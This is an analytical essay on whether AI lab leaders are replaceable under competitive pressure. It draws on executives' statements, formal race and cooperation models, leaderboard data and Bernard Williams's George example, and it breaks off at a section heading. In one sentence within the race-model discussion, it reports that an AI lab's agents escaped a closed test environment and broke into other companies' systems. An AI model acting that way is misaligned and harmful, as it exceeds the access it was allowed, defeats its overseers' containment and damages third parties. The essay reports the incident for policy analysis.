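# Replaceability of AI lab leaders under competitive pressure

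## What does it mean to say that an AI lab's leader is replaceable?

According to the replaceability argument, one leader's restraint changes little because a rival or a successor would do what that leader declined to do. In artificial intelligence, the argument concerns the heads of the companies that train the most capable models. Several of them have said that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and when asked why they build it anyway, they often answer that others would build it if they stopped. If they are right, it matters little who runs an AI company or what that person believes.

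In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping powerful AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable" (Amodei, 2026). By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which can work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He argues that such AI emerges almost on its own from enough data and computing power, and that "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He expects the same of countries. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian states would carry on, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop while the potential gains are so large and nobody can enforce a deal.

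Amodei did allow for what he called a "slight moderation". Democracies could deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment for a few years and use the time gained to build more carefully, while law and industry standards governed the rivalry among their own companies. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, nonetheless read the passage as affirming Amodei's commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless.

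In June 2025 Elon Musk said that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He is quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the industry's severest critics. They report that some people at AI labs "explicitly say that a race to the bottom is inevitable" (a race to the bottom is competition in which each lab cuts safety measures because the others might), so they may as well join in and enjoy themselves. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons that the companies' motives include an element of "If we don't do it, somebody else will", along with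 a desire for money and, in some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity.

Neither critic thinks the argument is the whole explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on habituation to risk and on ordinary optimism, and they point out that people did not give the current reply, that China will get there first, when OpenAI began. That is a fair reason to doubt that the argument is always the speaker's real motive, but an executive who uses it as an excuse may still be right about what rivals would do. Only evidence about rivals and successors can show whether he is.

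### The labs, their heads and what the heads decide

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In December 2026, Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the newest frontier model at the start of that month (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*). Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which has been publicly listed since 19 November. Google DeepMind changed leaders in the summer. Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) that Hassabis, its co-founder, would become the unit's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu has led the lab since.

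Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. He renamed the business SpaceXSI in October (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*), and Michael Nicolls is its president. Meta and Microsoft have teams with similar ambitions. As of November 2025, Alexandr Wang headed Meta's Superintelligence Labs and Mustafa Suleyman headed Microsoft's superintelligence team (Rediff, 2025).

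Here, a lab's leader means whoever makes the final decision on the matter in question, because that is not always one obvious person. Altman and Amodei run whole companies, while Kavukcuoglu and Nicolls run divisions and someone above them controls the money.

The first of those decisions is whether to have a lab at all. Amodei worked in AI before Anthropic existed, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking himself whether he should be in the field. Once the company exists, its head approves training runs, which turn data and computing power into a model. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large volume of human work, and continues with post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. The head decides when a run starts and how much computing power it gets, and can postpone it, as Amodei did with Anthropic's next model in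 the autumn of 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post about that delay, sensibly points out that nobody outside the company ever saw the original date. Outsiders can therefore hardly check how a leader uses this control over timing.

Releasing a model to customers or the public is a separate decision from training it, and a lab can use a model internally for months without releasing it. A leader who holds back a release keeps a capability from the public but doesn't prevent it from existing. Leaders also choose their customers. Amodei considers it important to supply the intelligence and defence agencies of the United States and its democratic allies, while Musk's company rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own models.

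Leaders also divide staff, time and computing power between safety work and everything else. Musk reportedly told his engineers that revenue per graphics processor mattered more than benchmark scores, which is the same kind of allocation decision, though unrelated to safety. Finally, leaders take public positions. On 30 November 2026 Altman called for limits on how far machine intelligence may exceed that of people, and Amodei asked Congress for a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their successors.

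### Ahead and behind

A lab's lead is how much sooner it reaches a given capability than the next lab. Executives talk about leads in months. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimated in his November essay that the American frontier labs are usually at most a few months apart, and that their advantage over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Amodei is an interested party, and his estimate is hard to check because outsiders compare released models, while a lab may have a better one in house.

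Labs' positions shift within a year. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Business Standard, 2026) relays a report that four new Gemini models had restored Google's standing, and quotes Kavukcuoglu's remark that "being at the frontier is priority zero". SpaceX lost ground. *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in August Musk renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", and *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in November Nicolls told staff they were falling behind Anthropic. Both stories rest on reporting by the New York Times. SpaceX is behind in models even though it owns computing capacity that the labs ahead of it pay to use, so a lab can trail for reasons other than a shortage of machines.

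Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones, might change how much a lead matters. In its full form, it happens without human involvement. A partial form already exists, since Kavukcuoglu says that Google's models increasingly help to develop the next ones under human oversight. Amodei calls the full form "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", and thinks that present systems cannot do it but that systems in the near future may. In his January essay he warned of a runaway advantage, in which the leader in powerful AI extends its lead and becomes difficult to catch. That possibility is in tension with his claim that others would build the technology nearly as fast. If leads compound, a rival that is three months behind today may fall further behind, and who builds the technology first would matter much more.

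### A replaceable act and a replaceable person

People who invoke replaceability tend to conflate two claims. The first is that another lab would do the same thing, at about the same time and in about the same way, if this lab did not. The second is that the leader's likely successor would make the same choices.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe reasoning that involves both kinds of replaceability, though they apply it to an employee. An OpenAI researcher who sees the danger may think that OpenAI will carry on without him if he resigns, and that Google would carry on if OpenAI closed. The first claim is about who fills a post and the second is about which company acts, so they need different evidence.

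A lab's leader can be replaceable when the leader's act is not, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a lab has a model that can break into most computer networks, and no rival will have one for a year. The chief executive releases it, as would anyone else the board might have appointed. The chief executive is replaceable, but the act is not, because without it the world would have been spared such a tool for a year. Now suppose a rival is one week behind and sure to release its own model. The chief executive withholds the model on grounds of conscience, though any likely successor would have sold it. The chief executive is not replaceable, because the lab's conduct depends on who is in charge. The act is still replaceable, because the rival puts such a tool on the market a week later.

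The change at Google DeepMind looks like a case of a replaceable leader. Peers reports in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu, not Hassabis, was already running the lab day to day, and concludes that the announcement did not mean much. But this continuity of management is weak evidence that Hassabis was replaceable. A successor who has worked beside his predecessor for years may run the same meetings and still decide differently when a release looks dangerous, and nobody can say what Hassabis would have done with the models that came out after August.

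### Counterfactual impact, and what there is to change

A leader's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the leader chosen otherwise or had someone else been in charge. These two alternatives correspond to the two senses of replaceable. Nobody observes what would have happened in either case, so estimates have to rest on indirect evidence, such as how soon rivals reached the same capability or how a lab behaved after its leader left.

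Whether a leader is replaceable also depends on which outcome one is considering. A leader might change whether a capability arrives at all, when it arrives, how safely it arrives, or who controls it. On the first of these, Amodei thinks the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor.

A lab's withdrawal could still affect timing, as he concedes with the word "nearly" in his January sentence. If a lab that is four months ahead gives up for good, and its rivals neither speed up nor slow down in response, the capability arrives about four months late. Under the same assumption, the withdrawal of the second-place lab delays nothing. That is a large assumption, because Amodei himself writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which means that the leading lab's choices affect the speed of the labs behind it.

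On safety, Amodei argues in the November essay that the size of the danger depends largely on what AI's builders, and the societies that govern it, choose to do. Whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. The risk of people losing control of it depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well the developer can inspect its internal workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that all will go well if everyone does the job properly. The complaint is reasonable, but two labs can build equally capable systems with unequal care even if Amodei's optimism is unfounded.

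Two worlds could have the same AI system, on the same date and with the same safeguards, and still differ greatly because different actors controlled it. In his January essay, Amodei ranks the actors whose control of powerful AI worries him: first the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then the AI companies themselves.

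Amodei's two positions of 2026 can both be true because they concern different outcomes. In January he held that one company's decision not to build powerful AI barely affects whether or when it arrives. In November he held that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer than it would be without the company, partly through what he calls a Race to the Top, in which one lab's safety practices push rivals to adopt them. But neither he nor other executives can use the first claim to excuse every choice they make, since the second implies that many of those choices matter.

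### The argument in premises

No executive has laid the argument out step by step. A version strong enough to support the conclusion needs something like the following.

Premise 1 (ability): If one frontier lab declines to do something, at least one other lab is able to do it.

Premise 2 (willingness): That other lab would go ahead, and the first lab's restraint would not lead it to hold back as well.

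Premise 3 (likeness): The other lab would do it about as safely, and would put the result in much the same hands.

Premise 4 (delay): The time that restraint gains is too short for anyone to put to good use.

Preliminary conclusion: The act is replaceable.

Premise 5 (succession): A leader whose restraint badly hurt the lab would soon either change course or lose the post to someone who would.

Premise 6 (no binding agreement): No contract, law or treaty can hold all the labs to the same restraint.

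Main conclusion: One leader's restraint changes little, and neither would a better leader.

The act is replaceable only if premises 1 to 4 all hold. Premise 5 independently supports much the same conclusion. It concerns the pressure on the person, which researchers try to derive from the payoffs in formal models of races, and it could be true even of a lab with no close rival. Premise 6 rules out another way for a leader to make a difference. Without it, a leader could accept the first five premises and still change a great deal by helping to bring about a rule that bound everyone.

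Premise 3 is the one that AI lab leaders' own statements most undermine. Many leaders justify their work by saying that others would be less careful, or that a worse government would get there first. Anyone who says this denies premise 3, and so denies that the act is replaceable. "Better us than them" may be a good reason to stay in the race, but it depends on the speaker making a difference, so it is fair to ask whether he does build more carefully than the people he has in mind.

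The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now want to make premise 6 false. Their trouble is with unilateral action, in which one lab acts without assurance that its rivals will do the same. OpenAI has said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and its essay of 30 November proposed shared ones, which would keep cautious labs from falling to a competitive disadvantage, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises the proposal. OpenAI's earlier *AI progress and recommendations* urged frontier labs to agree on common safety principles. When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, the limits he proposed depended on coordination across the industry rather than on Anthropic alone, as Umoh (2026) noted in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. Krueger thinks the executives give up on coordination too early.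 He told the Canadian committee that they generally do not believe anyone can defuse the race, and that they are mistaken. The race could not continue at anything like its present pace without huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them, he said, and governments could control both.

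## How could competition take the decision out of a leader's hands?

According to premise 5 of the argument, a leader whose restraint badly hurt the lab would soon change course or lose the post. Someone has to cause that harm. Investors can withhold money, researchers can leave, customers can switch to another model, and officials can stop listening to the lab.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They know the companies well, but because they are asking for government action, they also have a reason to stress what companies cannot do by themselves.

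### What a cautious lab could lose

A lab pays for a frontier model long before the model brings in revenue. It raises the money from investors who expect its models to rank with the best, and spends much of it on computing power. If the lab slows down and investors stop expecting this, they ask for better terms or stay away. The lab can then afford less computing power, and its next model is weaker.

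Some labs are more exposed to this than others. The forecasting company FutureSearch compared them when Meta's 2026 spending was still only planned. It put Google ahead on computing power because Google has its own chips and a lot of capacity, while OpenAI and Anthropic depended on other companies' machines. The head of Google's lab has to persuade a rich parent company, but Altman and Amodei have to persuade outsiders repeatedly.

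Investors react when they think the ranking of the labs has changed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which seemed to have caught up with American models at low cost. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, says the release caused a panic among American technology companies and investors. No American lab had held back for safety that month, so the episode doesn't show how investors would react to a deliberate pause. They have a lot at stake, as Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on optimism about AI.

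Some evidence suggests that a lab can be known for caution and still keep its researchers. The departures that attracted attention were from OpenAI, which some of its staff thought careless. Nearly half of its safety staff had left by early 2025. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and another, Steven Adler, said that the pace of development terrified him. FutureSearch thought OpenAI would have had the best talent of any lab without these departures, and judged Anthropic to have the strongest staff and the lowest attrition. That is a forecaster's opinion, and Anthropic was building frontier models the whole time. A lab that stopped building them might well lose people who want to do that work. Ethics Unwrapped suggests that few researchers would take a six-month break while a competitor might get there first.

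Customers have close substitutes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On the standard formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. A customer who switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would hardly notice the difference in an ordinary conversation, although moving a business's software from one model to another takes work.

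Customers also notice a late product more easily than an unsafe one. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that people who did not build a complex AI system can rarely judge how safe it is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. If they are right, a leader who delays a release to test it bears the whole cost of the delay but gets little of the benefit.

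Loss of influence is the hardest of these consequences to check. The labs with the most capable models do have influence. Altman said in July 2026 that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the employees' petition. In April Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and the Trump administration responded by becoming a gatekeeper to the industry. A lab well behind the frontier would have had no such discovery to disclose. But Axios also reports that the campaign for a slowdown began with sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres, none of whom had a frontier model. Building a frontier model is evidently not the only way to change the debate, and a chief executive who claims otherwise has an interest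 in people believing it.

All these people penalise a lab for falling behind. They penalise caution only to the extent that it has this effect, which can be small. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, updated its index in September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Meta was the third-ranked lab. So the pressure on a leader depends on how much a precaution slows the lab and how close the next lab is.

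### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. The paper was written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published in *AI and Society* in 2016. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

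After that, only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much each team minds a rival winning. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

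Suppose that there are two teams, that both know both capabilities, and that the front-runner is ahead by Δ. This lead is a gap in capability, measured on the same scale as safety, rather than a length of time. The front-runner chooses a safety level s. To overtake, the rival has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so it must set its own safety below s − Δ. It then wins, and its payoff is the probability that its AI works, which is just under s − Δ. If the rival stays behind, the front-runner wins, the front-runner's AI works with probability s, and the rival gets s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if

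s − Δ > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The front-runner can raise its safety as far as Δ/e without tempting the rival to overtake. Above that level it loses the race. Below it, the front-runner adds risk and gains nothing, since it was going to win anyway. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the front-runner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

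With a lead of 0.2, the result depends heavily on enmity:

| Enmity | Front-runner's safety | Probability of disaster | Rival's payoff if it stays behind | Rival's payoff if it overtakes (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In the first two rows, the rival does equally well either way, which determines the front-runner's safety level. In the last row, the formula gives 2, so the cap applies. The rival could win there with a safety level just under 0.8, but it minds losing so little that it prefers the other team's certain success.

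The paper suggests that real teams might reach such a point in small steps. In the first row, if both teams begin at full safety, the rival can move ahead by cutting its safety to 0.75. The front-runner then cuts to 0.9 and regains the lead, and the rival drops to 0.65. The cuts continue until the rival has no precautions left and the front-runner is at 0.2, an outcome neither team wanted.

In this model, a leader has more discretion the further ahead the team is. At enmity 1, a team that is ahead by 0.1 can maintain a safety level of 0.1, and a team that is ahead by 1 can maintain total safety. The leader's conscience makes no difference, because any two people who wanted to win and to avoid a disaster would choose the same safety level in the same position. Replacing the head of the team with another such person would therefore not change the result.

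Enmity is the exception, because it describes the attitudes of the people in charge. Halving it gives the front-runner as much extra room for safety as doubling its lead. "Racing to the Precipice" proposes lowering enmity by building trust between groups, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. The paper assumes that all teams feel the same enmity, but the derivation still works if the two teams differ, in which case only the rival's enmity matters. The front-runner's leader therefore gains no room for safety by feeling goodwill towards the rival lab, but does gain it by being someone whose victory that lab could accept.

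A lab that says "better us than them" may fear that its rival would be careless, or it may fear what the rival would do with an AI that worked perfectly. Only the second fear is enmity, since the model already accounts for carelessness in the rival's safety level. Amodei describes the second fear when he ranks the governments and companies whose control of powerful AI worries him.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a front-runner who refuses to cut corners, but the outcome follows from their payoffs. Suppose again that the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, and that the front-runner stays at full safety whatever the rival does. The rival can win with a safety level just under 0.8, and has no reason to go lower, because a disaster would be as bad for it as for anyone. The front-runner then loses, which it considers a very bad outcome, but the probability of disaster is about 20%, compared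 with 80% if both teams race.

A third team can reverse this. If it is 0.05 behind the second team and the front-runner again stays at full safety, the second and third teams race each other. The second wins with a safety level of 0.05, and the probability of disaster rises to 95%. Whether one leader's restraint helps therefore depends on how close the labs behind the leader are to each other.

### More teams and more information

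Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens as more teams join the race and as teams learn more about one another. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit, µ. When µ is large, the winner depends mostly on skill, and teams gain little by cutting corners. The researchers compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's.

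When enmity is 1 and µ is 2, their formulas put the probability of disaster with two teams at zero if neither knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. With five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. Adding teams always increases the danger when capabilities are wholly unknown or wholly public. It can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

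In the model, the race is never most dangerous when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that does not know how close the race is has less reason to cut its precautions for a narrow win. When capabilities are public, the danger returns if the top two teams turn out to be close, though at low enmity and low µ public information can still be safer than private. AI labs are much nearer to the public case, since they publish test scores and outsiders rank them within days.

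The authors suggest that teams keep their models' capabilities secret when capability or enmity is high, but they add that secrecy gets in the way of trust, and without trust the labs can hardly reach an agreement.

### When is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma". Askell and colleagues explain more carefully when that is true. In their model, a lab cooperates if it keeps investing an acceptable amount in responsible development, and defects if it does not. Cooperating labs still compete on everything else.

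There are four possible payoffs for a lab. It gets a if both labs cooperate, b if it cooperates and the other defects, c if it defects and the other cooperates, and d if both defect. Let p be the probability, in this lab's view, that the other will cooperate. Cooperation is then rational if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Suppose that a is 4, b is 0, c is 5 and d is 2. A lab that defects gets 5 instead of 4 if the other lab cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the other lab defects. Both labs therefore defect and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both cooperated. Trust can't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gives a higher payoff at every value of p.

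Now suppose that customers leave a lab that is less careful than its competitor, which lowers c from 5 to 3. A lab then expects to do better by cooperating if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which each side is willing to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, one for each term in the inequality:

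- high trust, or a higher p
- shared upside, or more to gain when everybody cooperates
- low exposure, or less to lose by cooperating alone
- low advantage, or less to gain by defecting alone
- shared downside, or a worse result when everybody defects

Outside institutions can alter several of these at once. Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. The paper's most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces penalize them for safety failures. These forces are weaker in AI, where regulators know little about the systems and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Cooperation is even harder when two labs are nearly tied for the lead, because a lab that defects alone is then more likely to win the race.

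How much a leader can do depends on which game the labs are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a chief executive's promise to cooperate would change little, since the other labs would defect even if they believed it, and only a rule that changes the payoffs would help. In a stag hunt, a leader can change what rivals do if they believe the promise. The petition's signatories wanted a framework that could throttle development. People in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for that, but so would people in a stag hunt who did not trust each other, so the petition doesn't show which game the labs are in.

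Askell and colleagues also want companies to be open about their intentions and conduct, because openness raises p. This is consistent with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, since the danger in the race model comes from knowing how capable rivals are. A lab could let outsiders inspect its safety work without revealing how good its next model is.

Several of the assumptions don't hold for real labs. Askell and colleagues admit that cooperation comes in degrees, that a lab may neglect safety without having decided to, and that rivals often cannot tell whether a lab is keeping an agreement. They treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they do not find this plausible and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, although companies that come second can copy the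 first one's research and often do better.

The simple one-round game is too pessimistic, because the labs compete again with every release and each can reward or punish what the other did last time. There is less reason for optimism if AI progress becomes very fast, because the race is then closer to a single round. This would happen, for example, if recursive self-improvement gave one lab a lead that kept growing.

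The race model has a different weakness. It assumes that precautions always slow a lab down. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, so in that case too little caution slowed the lab down. The model also assumes that one lab wins and only that lab's safety matters, whereas several labs already have powerful systems and any of them can cause an accident.

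Older industries provide some evidence on whether companies can cooperate voluntarily. Askell and colleagues compare the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf. Most observers consider the nuclear scheme more successful. A likely reason is that it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor it and impose penalties.

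### How small are the leads?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 was first on this index for 352 days from March 2023. After that, 17 models took first place up to June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Those are models, and a lab often overtakes itself. Epoch AI also lists each record-setting model with its maker, and the dates show how long each lab stayed in front after GPT-4's year at the top:

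| Lab in first place | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | – |

First place in Epoch's scores passed from one lab to another nine times in a little over two years. The last change is doubtful because Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, well within the margin of error, and an earlier edition of the scores ranked them in the opposite order. OpenAI led for about four-fifths of the period, so the lead was far more stable than the median stay in first place, seven weeks, suggests.

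But a lab can stay first for six months without being six months ahead. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and no other lab matched its score until Google did in mid-November, a little over three months later. Another lab matched the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, in less than seven weeks. These figures fit Amodei's estimate that the American frontier labs are usually a few months apart at most.

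The other American labs were further back. At the end of July 2026 the best models from Google, Meta and xAI all scored slightly lower on Epoch's index than OpenAI had in December 2025, so those companies were more than seven months behind. (Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.) Google's newer Gemini models have since improved its position. Rankings also depend on the measure used. In March 2026 OpenAI was first on Epoch's index but last of the four American companies in the Arena ratings.

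A lab's lead limits how long it can spend on precautions that its rivals don't take. If the nearest rival is seven weeks behind and skips a precaution, the leading lab can spend up to seven weeks on it without falling behind. Some useful tests can be done in that time, but a pause long enough to answer a hard research question about controlling AI probably would not fit unless the rivals paused as well.

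## If another lab would do it anyway, what does one leader's refusal change?

A lab that refuses to build something may still delay its arrival. Premise 4 of the replaceability argument is that the delay is too short to be useful. The length of the delay depends on how close the other labs are to building the same thing.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose the leading lab is about to reach some capability, and the next lab will reach it a time g later. The leading lab now delays by D. The capability exists as soon as either lab gets there, so the frontier slips by the smaller of the two times:

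slip = min(D, g)

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic put off its next model by six weeks. A delay of that length by the leading lab sets the frontier back the full six weeks if the next lab is three months behind. If the next lab is two weeks behind, the frontier is set back only two weeks, and the leader ends up four weeks behind its rival. The same delay by the second-place lab alone doesn't set the frontier back.

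But a delay by the second lab does count if the leader delays too. Suppose the second lab is two weeks behind the leader and the third is three months behind. If only the leader delays by six weeks, the frontier slips by two weeks. If both delay by six weeks, the leader arrives in week 6, the second lab in week 8 and the third in about week 13, so the frontier slips by six weeks. The second lab's delay would achieve nothing by itself, but combined with the leader's it delays the frontier by four more weeks. The second lab's chief executive can therefore truthfully say that holding back changes nothing only if the leader isn't holding back.

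The formula also treats the labs as if they learned nothing from each other. In fact followers read the leader's papers, try its products, hire its staff and see which expensive ideas worked before paying to try them. Let s be the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader. A delay of D then sets the follower back by sD, and

slip = min(D, g + sD)

If D is six months, g is two months and s is one half, the follower loses three months and arrives after five. The frontier is delayed by five months, compared with two months without spillovers.

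This assumes that the leader pauses early enough for the whole pause to slow the follower. If the leader instead stops just short of the capability, the follower has two months of work left and does it at half speed, so the slip is four months. That is also the longest the leader can delay in this example without being overtaken. In general that limit is g/(1 − s), so a seven-week lead would allow a delay of fourteen weeks if half the follower's progress depended on the leader.

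The value of s is guesswork, and the leading lab partly controls it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts lists lab policies that slow other labs, such as publishing less research that helps them (Grace, 2022). A lab could publish less without pausing its own work. But a lab that already publishes little has less help to withdraw, so its pause would hold rivals back less.

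Both formulas assume that rivals keep the same pace during the delay. If the rival speeds up by *a*, the slip becomes min(D, g + sD − *a*). Suppose the gap is two months and there are no spillovers. If the rival hires the leader's engineers and gains one month, the slip falls to one month. If it gains three months, the capability arrives a month earlier than it would have without the pause. If the rival slows down because it no longer fears losing, *a* is negative and the slip can exceed the gap.

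The likelier response probably depends on how long the delay lasts. A lab that pauses for six weeks keeps its staff and its contracts for computing power, so rivals can take little from it. A lab that closes for good releases everything it had. Chips are especially easy to pass on. SpaceX, for example, rents data-centre capacity to its competitors. The rival's safety can also change, because in the race model a follower that sees a chance to win takes just enough risk to overtake.

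### When rivals replace only part of what a lab withdraws

The harm from some products depends on how many people use them or how much money goes into the next generation, as well as on when the capability first exists. For these products, a rival rarely replaces everything a lab withdraws.

In an ordinary market, when one supplier leaves, the price rises, so other suppliers sell more and some customers buy less. Suppose that for every 1% rise in price, the remaining suppliers increase their sales by 2% of the market and customers cut their purchases by 1%. Rivals then replace two-thirds of the missing supply, so if the departing supplier had 9% of the market, total sales fall by about 3%.

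When a supplier leaves a market, total sales stay the same only if its rivals can expand without raising prices, or if customers will pay any price. Sales fall by the supplier's full share only if rivals cannot expand at all. AI companies are between these extremes, and rivals can replace more of the lost supply over time. When chips are scarce, a lab cannot quickly serve all of a departing competitor's customers, but over several years it can build more data centres or take over the ones its competitor gave up.

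### George and the weapons laboratory

Sometimes the slip is close to zero because rivals would replace nearly everything. Philosophers discussed what a person should do in such a situation long before there were AI labs. The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall.

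In Williams's story, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. The older man made the offer partly to keep that chemist out.

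The older chemist's argument resembles the AI executive's "better us than them". Williams thinks utilitarians would say George should obviously take the job. They accept what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that a person who knowingly lets a worse outcome happen is responsible for it, even if someone else brings it about. On this view, it doesn't matter in itself whether George or the other man does the research.

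Williams thinks that this answer is wrong in George's case. People build their lives around commitments, and George's opposition to these weapons may be one of his. Under a theory that requires him to set it aside whenever other people's plans change the calculation, his actions are determined by their projects rather than his own convictions. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity. He does not claim that integrity should always decide the matter. In his other example, an army captain will spare nineteen of twenty captives if a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously.

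Williams also imagines the captain telling Jim that his refusal leaves him with no alternative but to shoot all twenty. The captain would be lying, Williams writes, "like most who use that phrase", because he has intentions of his own and chooses to act on them. A rival that releases a dangerous model after another lab declines to is also making its own choice. The same is true of an executive who says that competition leaves him no alternative, so although he compares himself to Jim, he is in the captain's position from the rival's point of view.

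Williams admits that his examples restrict what the characters can do. George can only accept or refuse. The head of an AI lab can also delay, test for longer, withhold a release, tell the public what the tests found or ask for a law. Even if the argument settled George's choice, it would not settle which of these options an executive should choose.

### Clean hands and their price

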